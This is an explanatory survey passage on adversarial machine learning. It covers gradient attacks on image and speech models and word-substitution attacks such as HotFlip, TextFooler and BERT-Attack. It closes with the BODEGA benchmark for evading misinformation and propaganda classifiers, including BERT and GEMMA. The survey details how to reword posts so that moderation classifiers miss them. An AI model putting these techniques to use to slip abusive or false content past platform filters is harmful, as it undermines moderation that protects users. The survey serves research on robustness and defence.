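# Adversarial machine learning from images to social media: which attacks and defences carry over

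## Attacks on image and speech classifiers, and what social-media data look like

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The best-known attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed to make a classifier err, without changing the correct label. Much of the field developed around photographs and, a little later, sound recordings. Social-media platforms also depend on classifiers to filter abusive comments, flag misinformation and find bots (accounts run by software), and the people behind those posts and accounts often have good reason to want the classifiers to fail. Researchers have therefore tried the methods from images on text and on networks of accounts. Judging how well the methods carry over requires knowing what they do on the data they were developed for,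 and how well they work even there.

### What attackers change and what they know

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model, for example by rewording an insult until a toxicity filter lets it through. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, for example by adding wrongly labelled posts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of such attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

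Researchers also state how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute how any change to the input will affect the output. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model, such as its architecture. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Attackers outside a platform usually have only black-box access, but they can train a surrogate model, create adversarial examples against it, and send them to the real target. This method depends on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made against one model to fool another.

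Every attack also needs a limit, called the perturbation budget, because an attacker who may change everything can swap in a different picture. For images, the budget is most often a maximum change to each pixel value, called an ℓ∞ bound.

### Small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a neural network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. Because finding the exact minimum is hard, they approximated it by using a standard optimiser to minimise the sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label (the loss is the measure of error that training reduces). Against AlexNet, a prominent image classifier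 of the time, this produced pictures that people could hardly tell from the originals and that the network labelled "ostrich".

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that the digits were hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The same network got none right when the digits had far smaller adversarial changes. Adversarial digits made against one network also fooled others, which is called transfer. Those made against a network with two layers of 200 units caused a network with two layers of 100 units to misclassify 20.3% of them, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Another model in the same experiment misclassified only 2.7%, so transfer varied between models.

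Why should tiny changes do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that begins with the simplest classifier there is, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the attacker may move every input by at most ε. The best choice is to move each one by exactly ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every input then pushes the score in the same direction. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score moves by

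ε · m · n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Suppose a linear classifier's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001, and an attacker shifts every input by ε = 0.01 in the direction that lowers the "cat" score. On a scale from 0 to 1, that shift is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The score falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, this can take an image from 68% "cat" to 32% "cat", though no single input has changed visibly. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by only about 0.004.

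A deep network is not linear, but one can treat its loss as if it were linear close to a given image. This yields the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss of a model with parameters θ on image x with correct label y, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. The attacker needs only the sign of each entry. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes this one, so the attack takes little more computation than a single training step. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which visibly changes the images but leaves the digits legible, and made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

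The linear explanation has not held up entirely. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses markedly more regions than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the explanation's starting assumption. The arithmetic above still shows why having many adjustable inputs helps an attacker so much, but it is a weaker account of what goes wrong inside a deep network.

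### Repeating the step, and training against it

If the loss is not really linear, one large step can miss, and several small ones should do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small gradient sign step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Both operations require that an input can change by a fractional amount and remain valid, which is true of pixels.

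Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the standard defence on this attack. They wrote down what a robust model ought to achieve as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the budget allows, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches S for the change δ that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer minimum is training. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current model, then updates the parameters on the attacked images instead of the clean ones.

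PGD is not guaranteed to find the true inner maximum, and if it does not, the model may be learning to resist only a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places but reached nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as experimental evidence, though not proof, that an attack using gradients alone is unlikely to find a much higher loss.

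The success of adversarial training depends heavily on the attack that generates the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had already cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on them. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at larger perturbation budgets, the networks fitted the narrow set of examples that a single step produces and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, as small networks trained with PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class.

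Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. The adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged images) of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture under ordinary training. Its robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) was 45.8% against 20 steps of white-box PGD. Transfer attacks did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made on a separately trained copy of the robust network. When the surrogate was the same architecture without adversarial training, accuracy was 86.0%, only 1.3 percentage points below clean accuracy.

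### How far images have come

CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 is still the standard benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models on it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is stronger than plain PGD.

| Model on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | RobustBench, late 2020 |
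| PGD adversarial training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench, late 2020 |
| Best entry of late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | RobustBench, late 2020 |
| Best entry of April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench, April 2026 |

The top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 dates from 2024. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but it ranks second because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Many image defences have fared far worse under attacks designed specifically against them.

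In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million synthetic images to train the leading model. They also fitted curves to many training runs to predict how accuracy on attacked images would improve with more computing power. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 high-end chips busy for some 3,000 years. Their small study of human viewers suggests a reason for the limit. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. By the definition given earlier, such images are not adversarial examples. Even for pixels, a numerical budget therefore only approximates the condition that the correct label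 stays the same.

Most robust models score well below the leader, and they lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with ordinary models. The robust models averaged 53.44% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, 30 models averaged 46.69% robust accuracy at half the budget. Faster training is still fragile. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a small network reaches 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training, but half the runs collapse without an added safeguard.

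*Position* (2025), a critical essay on adversarial research with language models, counts small perturbations among the "toy" problems on which progress has been slow. That seems fair, although going from 0% to nearly 74% against strong white-box attacks is a real gain. Later researchers carried over to social media a partly successful approach with a known drawback.

### Speech: a sequence that is still continuous

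Unlike a photograph, a written post is a sequence, in which order and timing matter, and it consists of discrete units. Speech is also a sequence, but not of discrete units, because a recording is a long list of amplitudes that an attacker can adjust by tiny amounts.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a network that turns recordings into text. They set themselves a harder goal than a mere error: the system had to transcribe the altered recording as a phrase of their choosing, letter for letter. DeepSpeech cuts a recording into 50 frames per second and gives, for each frame, a probability for every character and for a blank. Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same phrase once repeats and blanks are gone. The attackers therefore used the system's own training loss, which adds up the probability of all the sequences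 that yield the target phrase. They searched for a change δ that minimised

|δ|² + c · loss(x + δ, target)

where the constant c sets how much hitting the target counts against keeping the change small. They also capped the loudness of δ, lowering the cap each time the search succeeded and stopping when it failed. Gradients ran from the transcription back through every stage to the raw waveform.

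Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, tried to get each one transcribed as ten different wrong phrases in turn, and succeeded every time. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the original, so its peak was about 3% as high. They could also get music transcribed as speech and prevent speech from being transcribed at all.

Some results from images did not carry over to speech. A single gradient sign step could cause an error but could not produce a chosen phrase, because the loss fell at first and then stopped falling well short of the target. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the non-linearity of the audio preprocessing and of a network that passes its state from frame to frame. Their attack also had limits. It assumed white-box access, slight random noise could undo its basic version, and the altered recordings did not work when played through a loudspeaker and recorded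 by a microphone. Carlini and Wagner left open whether such examples transfer between speech systems.

Loudness is also a crude measure of what people notice. Human hearing has a threshold at each frequency, below which a sound is inaudible, and a louder sound nearby raises that threshold, as *Dompteur* (2021) explains. MP3 compression exploits this by discarding what listeners would not hear. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the same thresholds to limit how much energy the attack could add at each moment and in each frequency band. Before adding the perturbation, they aligned the target phrase with the parts of the recording that could best accommodate it.

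The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases against Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, and took under two minutes for a ten-second recording. In a listening test, nobody could make out the hidden phrases, and participants understood the original words as well as before. This attack was also white-box, and the files were fed straight into the recogniser. However, its limit on changes to the audio was based on what people perceive rather than on a number chosen for convenience, which fits the definition of an adversarial example more closely.

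Attacking speech was slower and more complicated because speech is a sequence, but the attacks still worked. Gradient methods could handle timing and alignment because they could still change every input value slightly.

### Posts as vectors, accounts as a network

A text classifier first represents a post as a list of words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each one in a table that holds a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for every vocabulary entry. (The term also covers vectors that represent whole texts or accounts.) With 300 numbers per word, a four-word comment becomes 1,200 numbers. Training adjusts the table along with the rest of the model, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. After the lookup, many current models adjust each word's vector based on the surrounding words, so "sick" has different vectors in "sick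 beat" and "sick child".

After the lookup, the computation is as continuous as it is for images, and a white-box attacker can compute a gradient for all 1,200 numbers. But an attacker can post only words, and a vector moved slightly away from its row in the table generally doesn't correspond to any word.

The text of a post is only part of what a platform holds. Accounts follow one another, reply and repost, and these relations form a graph: a set of nodes (accounts, posts or both) and the links between them. Each node also has features, such as the age of an account, its posting rate or an embedding of what it has written. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. In a basic version, each layer of the network updates the vector h of a node v as follows:

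h′ᵥ = σ( W · mean of hᵤ over v itself and all its neighbours u )

The model averages the node's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights W, and applies a simple non-linear function σ. Other versions weight the neighbours by how many links each has or by learned importance. One layer brings in information from direct neighbours, and a second layer adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. A last step turns the node's vector into a label, such as "bot" or "human". To classify a whole news story, a model can pool the vectors of all the accounts that spread it.

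Suppose an account has a single feature, a suspicion score of 0.9, and two neighbours with scores of 0.3 and 0.6. The average of the three scores is 0.6. If the account gains a link to a blameless account with a score of 0, the average falls to 0.45, although the account's own score has not changed. A link either exists or does not, so here too the attacker cannot make changes in small steps, and one new link also changes the averages of other accounts nearby.

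Evasion and poisoning are harder to distinguish for graphs than for photographs, because the accounts a platform wants to classify often belong to the same network as the labelled accounts it trains on. A false link added after training is an evasion attack, but it becomes a poisoning attack if the platform later retrains with that link in place.

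## Replacing words instead of adding noise

A white-box attacker can use a gradient to work out how to shift a word's vector, but then has to turn the shifted vector back into a word.

### A step that lands between words

Suppose a toxicity filter correctly flags the post "Please ignore this idiot", and each word's embedding has two numbers. The vector for "idiot" is (2.0, 1.0). The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector is g = (−0.5, 0.2), so lowering the first number or raising the second slightly increases the loss.

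A fast gradient sign step with ε = 0.3 moves the vector for "idiot" to (1.7, 1.3). No word in the vocabulary has that vector, so the attacker looks for the nearest word. The word "fool", at (1.2, 1.4), is 0.51 away, but "idiot" is only 0.42 away, so the search returns the original word and the post does not change. Taking many small steps and rounding to a real word after each one fails in the same way. A large step gets away from "idiot" but may land near an unrelated word. With ε = 1, the vector moves to (1.0, 2.0), where the nearest word is "Tuesday", at (0.8, 2.3), and the post becomes "Please ignore this Tuesday".

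Early attacks on text rounded to the nearest word. According to *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), one such method replaced every word with its nearest neighbour and produced incoherent text.

A short post also gives the attacker few words to change, and readers can see every replacement. An attack on an image can combine thousands of invisible changes, but in a four-word post the attacker has only four words to choose. The attacker cannot set a word's embedding numbers separately, because choosing the word fixes all of them at once. Even so, there are far too many combinations to try them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word post allows about 200,000 single replacements and about 19 billion ways of replacing two words.

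Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when they adapted gradient attacks to film reviews. They compared directions instead of rounding a shifted vector. For each word they attacked, they computed whether each number in its embedding should go up or down, then picked the dictionary word that best matched this pattern. By changing an average of 9 words in reviews of about 71 words, they made a small network misclassify all 2,000 of the reviews it had been trained on. One negative review became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The network classified this as praise. Human readers would not, but they would notice that the sentence is odd. Papernot and colleagues left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

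### Scoring each swap

If only real words are allowed, the attacker can use the gradient to compare real words. This is the idea behind HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed mainly for changing single characters but also tried on whole words. Let e_a be the embedding of the current word a, and e_b that of a possible replacement b. The estimated change in loss from the swap is

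(e_b − e_a) · g

The formula follows from how a model looks up embeddings. Each word corresponds to a list with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b changes the entry at a's place to 0 and the entry at b's place to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to any word w's entry is e_w · g, so the estimated effect of the swap is the slope for b minus the slope for a. A single backward pass gives g for every position in the post, and the attacker can use multiplication to score every possible swap.

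In the example, "fool" differs from "idiot" by (−0.8, 0.4), and the estimated change in loss is (−0.8)(−0.5) + (0.4)(0.2) = 0.48.

| Replacement for "idiot" | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | What becomes of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| moron | (2.1, 0.6) | −0.13 | Still an insult |
| fool | (1.2, 1.4) | +0.48 | Still an insult |
| Tuesday | (0.8, 2.3) | +0.86 | Nonsense |
| expert | (−1.0, 1.2) | +1.54 | No longer an insult |

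Swapping in "expert" raises the loss most. But a filter that lets "Please ignore this expert" through has made no error, because the swap also changed the correct label. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the old label, not whether that label still applies.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original, and the two embeddings to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They also ruled out changes to very common words such as "the", and swaps between forms of the same word. In the example, the similarity to "idiot" is about 0.92 for "fool", 0.72 for "Tuesday" and below zero for "expert", so "fool" is the best swap left.

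The formula is only an estimate because it assumes that the loss changes linearly from one word to another, and the distance between two words is much greater than a pixel step. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising versions of the text. Keeping b versions through r swaps takes about b × r forward and backward passes. Testing every swap by running the model would multiply that by the number of positions times the size of the vocabulary.

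HotFlip worked well on characters, but the constraints left few possible swaps for words. Against a network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, one or two word swaps produced 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly. Some were convincing. One sentence called a film "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable" but its title a good name, and replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the network's classification. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples were too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

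### Trying words until one works

An outsider has no gradient anyway. But if an attack comes down to comparing candidate words, an attacker who can see the model's confidence scores can simply submit the candidates. TextFooler, by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, does this in five steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in confidence for the new label. Rank the words by this score and drop very common ones.
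2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Insert each remaining candidate into the text. Convert the old and new versions into one vector each with a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discard the candidate if the vectors are too far apart.
5. If any candidate changes the prediction, choose the one that keeps the text most similar and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and go on to the next word in the ranking.

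The second step needs special embeddings. Ordinary ones often place "good" and "bad" close together, because the two words occur in similar contexts. TextFooler uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

Ranking the words shows where the model is sensitive, as the gradient did in HotFlip. Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking mattered on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers adapted to many classification tasks. On single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When it changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

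BERT learned language partly by filling in missing words, and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses this ability to attack classifiers built on BERT itself. It also begins by ranking words, though it masks each word instead of deleting it. It then gives an unaltered BERT the full sentence and takes the words BERT rates most likely at each position. These candidates fit the sentence, while synonyms from a fixed list may not. The word to be replaced stays visible during this step because, if it were hidden, BERT might rate "I like the dog" as likely as "I like the cat".

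BERT's likely replacements can include antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms. For sentiment classification, Li and colleagues therefore used a dictionary to remove antonyms. They acknowledged that the remaining candidates could still mean the opposite of the original word or be unrelated to it.

Li and colleagues compared both methods with an older attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which uses a genetic algorithm to combine and modify altered texts. The table shows their results against BERT on IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words. BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 90.9%. The genetic attack's figures come from only 50 reviews, compared with 1,000 for the other two attacks.

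| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, 2018 | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler, 2019 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack, 2020 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

These results and the classifiers they tested are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, the results suggested that changing nine or ten words in a long review would usually make one of the best text classifiers available misclassify it.

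An attacker needs hundreds of queries for each text, which a platform could notice or block. Crafting the examples on a surrogate model would avoid these queries, but examples transferred poorly between models in Jin and colleagues' tests. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a simpler convolutional network. The attack transferred better when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, though models still got between 49% and 68% of those examples right.

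Poor search methods have not been the main obstacle to attacking text. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) reports an attempt to apply to text a successful black-box attack on images, which estimates the gradient from repeated queries. It brought minimal improvement, and simple searches among neighbouring words did about as well with very few queries. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) nevertheless returned to gradients in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, with an attack framework modelled on computer vision.

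### Checking whether the meaning survived

In image attacks, a small limit on pixel changes roughly guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing. Text has no equivalent limit, because replacing even one word in a hundred can reverse the meaning if that word is "not". Attackers have instead relied on proxies such as the distance between embeddings, and their success rates depend on how strict they make the thresholds.

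Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested how well the substitutes worked. They listed four constraints that an attack might have to meet, depending on its purpose: the new text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not look altered. They then sampled 100 successful examples per dataset from both TextFooler and the genetic attack, and collected ten answers on each from crowd workers.

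The workers saw both versions side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. In a separate test with single sentences from film reviews, workers distinguished real sentences from TextFooler's with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

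Some word replacements obviously fail to preserve the meaning. TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". It also changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which removes the criticism.

Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings for the same method, with judges scoring altered film-review sentences 0.91 out of 1 for similarity. Morris and colleagues attributed such differences largely to the question judges were asked. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed, so researchers have to ask about meaning directly.

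Morris and colleagues then tested how well TextFooler would work if its constraints matched human judgement. They used further surveys to set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences. They also switched to a different sentence encoder and added the grammar checker, but kept the same search method.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, stricter | Attack success, original constraints | Attack success, stricter |
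|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp, business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR, single review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The workers now spotted altered sentences with 58.8% accuracy. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it while keeping the other two constraints raised success on IMDB back to 87.1%.

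TextFooler had seemed to improve on the genetic algorithm because its constraints were looser. When both searches had to meet the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

A threshold strict enough to keep out most bad examples will also keep out some good ones, so we can't conclude that nearly nine in ten of TextFooler's successes were invalid. The stricter attack could also still only swap single words, and Morris and colleagues noted that models might do worse against full paraphrases. The workers disagreed a good deal too. In the first survey, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a typical example.

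An altered text can keep its correct label without keeping its meaning. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered review sentences as positive or negative, the labels agreed 92% of the time. Many of TextFooler's sentences had therefore changed in meaning but not in sentiment, and these still count as adversarial examples under the usual definition. In tests of BERT-Attack, human accuracy fell from 91% on original IMDB reviews to 85% on altered ones. It fell further, from 90% to 70%, on a task where people judged whether one sentence followed from another. On such a task, swapping a single word can change the right answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running, but "a girl is running" does not. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the many words that the paired sentences share.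 If people also get an altered text wrong, the classifier's error on it is weaker evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

### What a real attacker needs

A spammer or a troll may not care whether a sentence looks altered. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had mixed up several uses of adversarial text, such as finding security risks and creating extra training data. They said security research should use security tasks and start from what real attackers want. For this purpose they assembled Advbench, a collection of datasets for tasks that include detecting disinformation, toxicity and spam.

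*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had already called synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible for spam and social media, partly because they require resources such as dictionaries or embeddings. On this view, a real attacker would misspell words instead. The objection about resources is much weaker now that anyone can ask a language model for a paraphrase. The point about the attacker's aims still holds, and Morris and colleagues had allowed for it with the example of someone who downloads an illegally copied document, knows that it has been altered, and doesn't mind as long as the content is intact.

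So an attacker on social media can often ignore two of the four constraints, grammar and suspicion, since an ungrammatical insult is still insulting. But the message must still achieve the attacker's purpose, which can be a stricter requirement than keeping its label. "Please ignore this expert" is useless to someone who wanted to be abusive. A false claim about a vaccine may need to remain believable and still be about that vaccine, even if a looser version would also be labelled "misinformation". Similarity scores do not directly test whether a message still serves its purpose, yet research on security tasks continues to use them. *Q-FAKER* (2025) attacks classifiers on four Advbench tasks and measures the quality of its examples by similarity to the original, fluency and added grammatical errors.

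Recent checks suggest that swapping single words still preserves a message poorly, and that rewriting whole texts works better. In *LBA* (2026), the language model GPT-4o assessed several word-level attacks on film-review sentences. The best scored 66% for consistency with the original and 38% for fluency. *LBA*'s attacks had access only to the predicted label and could make few queries, which makes the task harder. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three human annotators checked 300 texts that language models had rewritten to evade detectors of AI-written text, and found at least 92% fluent and faithful to the topic. A text can stay on topic without keeping its meaning, so the two results are not directly comparable.

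Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with those of two people on 150 examples. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the people agreed with the model at 0.68 and 0.64 on whether two texts meant the same, which an attack needs to be valid. They agreed more, at 0.80 and 0.86, on whether the attack had worked by getting a model to make something up.

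Human attackers also sometimes change the meaning. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models reworded truthful and deceptive statements to mislead a classifier, and were told to keep the meaning. The researchers checked this by comparing how realistically the original and reworded statements followed from a summary of the events. They excluded the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human rewrites and none of the 278 by language models.

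## Misinformation classifiers attacked through their text

Researchers developed most word-swapping attacks using film and business reviews, whose writers have little reason to fool a classifier. But when a platform keeps blocking someone's false story, that person has a strong incentive to reword it and try again. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that measures how often rewording a text fools a classifier. Almost every earlier study of such attacks had used a different dataset, classifier and attack, so their results were hard to compare.

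### Tasks, classifiers and attackers

BODEGA has four tasks, each with 400 to 416 texts to attack. In every task the classifier chooses between two labels, credible and non-credible.

- Hyperpartisan news: whole articles, which count as non-credible if journalists had rated the source as strongly partisan. The classifier cannot check any facts, so it has to judge by style.
- Propaganda: single sentences from news articles, which count as non-credible if they use any of 14 techniques, such as flag-waving.
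- Fact checking: a one-sentence claim, together with passages from Wikipedia that support or refute it.
- Rumours: Twitter threads, which count as non-credible if the first post spreads a rumour. The attacked threads are all about the 2015 shooting at the magazine Charlie Hebdo, while the classifiers learned from threads about five other events.

The classifiers range widely in size. The smallest is a recurrent network with about 1 million parameters, which learned each task from scratch. The others are language models that Przybyła and colleagues adapted to each task: BERT, and two versions of Google's GEMMA with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some tasks were hard for all of them even without an attack. GEMMA 7B had an F-score of 0.97 in fact checking but only 0.68 on propaganda. (The F-score is 1 for a classifier that catches every non-credible text and raises no false alarms.)

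The attacker has grey-box access, knowing the type of model and its training data but not its parameters. They can submit unlimited versions of a text and see the classifier's confidence each time. They can also rewrite the Wikipedia evidence in fact checking and other people's replies in a rumour thread. Przybyła and colleagues justify allowing these rewrites by pointing out that people do vandalise Wikipedia and that an attacker can reply from anonymous accounts. The attacker still has more control than most people who post a false claim would have.

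### How the score works

BODEGA sets no minimum similarity that an attack must meet. It grades each successful attack by how close the new text is to the old one:

score = decision changed (1 or 0) × semantic similarity × character similarity

The semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model designed to compare machine translations and other generated text with a reference sentence. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. The edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

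One sentence in the propaganda set begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and praises the Trump administration's firmness with Russia. The recurrent network correctly labelled it propaganda, with 94.76% confidence. BERT-Attack, which replaces words with others that BERT predicts are likely in the context, then tried 26 versions. When it changed "Despite" to "Given", the network's label changed to "no propaganda", with 54.65% confidence.

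Turning "despite" into "given" takes six edits, and the sentence has 131 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or 0.95. If BLEURT rated the pair at 0.80, the score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the network's label had not changed, the score would be 0. An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts, including those where the attack failed.

The new sentence has a slightly different meaning, because "given" makes the hysteria a reason for the claim. But it still calls the left hysterical, so the propaganda label still fits.

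### Success rates

BERT-Attack was the strongest of the eight attacks overall. The table shows how often it got a non-credible text past a classifier that had caught the original, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Task | Recurrent network | BERT | GEMMA 2B | GEMMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% (565) | 95% (754) | 95% (762) | 55% (2,313) |
| Propaganda | 94% (50) | 79% (100) | 85% (94) | 78% (110) |
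| Fact checking | 85% (123) | 62% (207) | 76% (254) | 80% (174) |
| Rumours | 95% (131) | 69% (366) | 93% (259) | 100% (202) |

Przybyła and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, in which any change of label counts as a success, including from credible to non-credible. By that measure, rumour detection was the hardest task to attack, and BERT-Attack's success rate against GEMMA 7B was only 52%. They suggested this was because many posts in a thread hint at its credibility, so an attacker has to change a lot of them. But having many posts did not protect the classifier against someone trying to get a rumour labelled credible, which is what a real attacker would want.

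Some of these successes are not real, because the attack changed the meaning of the text. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples from each of the four tasks, all made by BERT-Attack against the recurrent network. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of those 14 were rumour threads and five were fact checks. The share is probably higher among lower-scoring examples.

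Small edits affected the meaning of news articles less, because articles repeat their message. In one article, "east Aleppo" became "south Aleppo", which is wrong but doesn't change the article's slant. In fact checking, a single character can change whether a claim is true. One claim correctly dated the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* to 1986, and BERT-Attack changed the year to 1987. The classifier was right to change its label, because the claim was now false, but BODEGA still counted this as a successful attack.

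### A competition that rewarded the wrong changes

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of InCrediblAE, a competition based on BODEGA and held at the CheckThat! evaluation lab. Six teams attacked classifiers for the four BODEGA tasks and a fifth task, spotting tweets that support false claims about COVID-19. The classifiers for each task were the recurrent network, BERT, and a version of RoBERTa (a model closely related to BERT) that the organisers had also trained on examples made by BERT-Attack.

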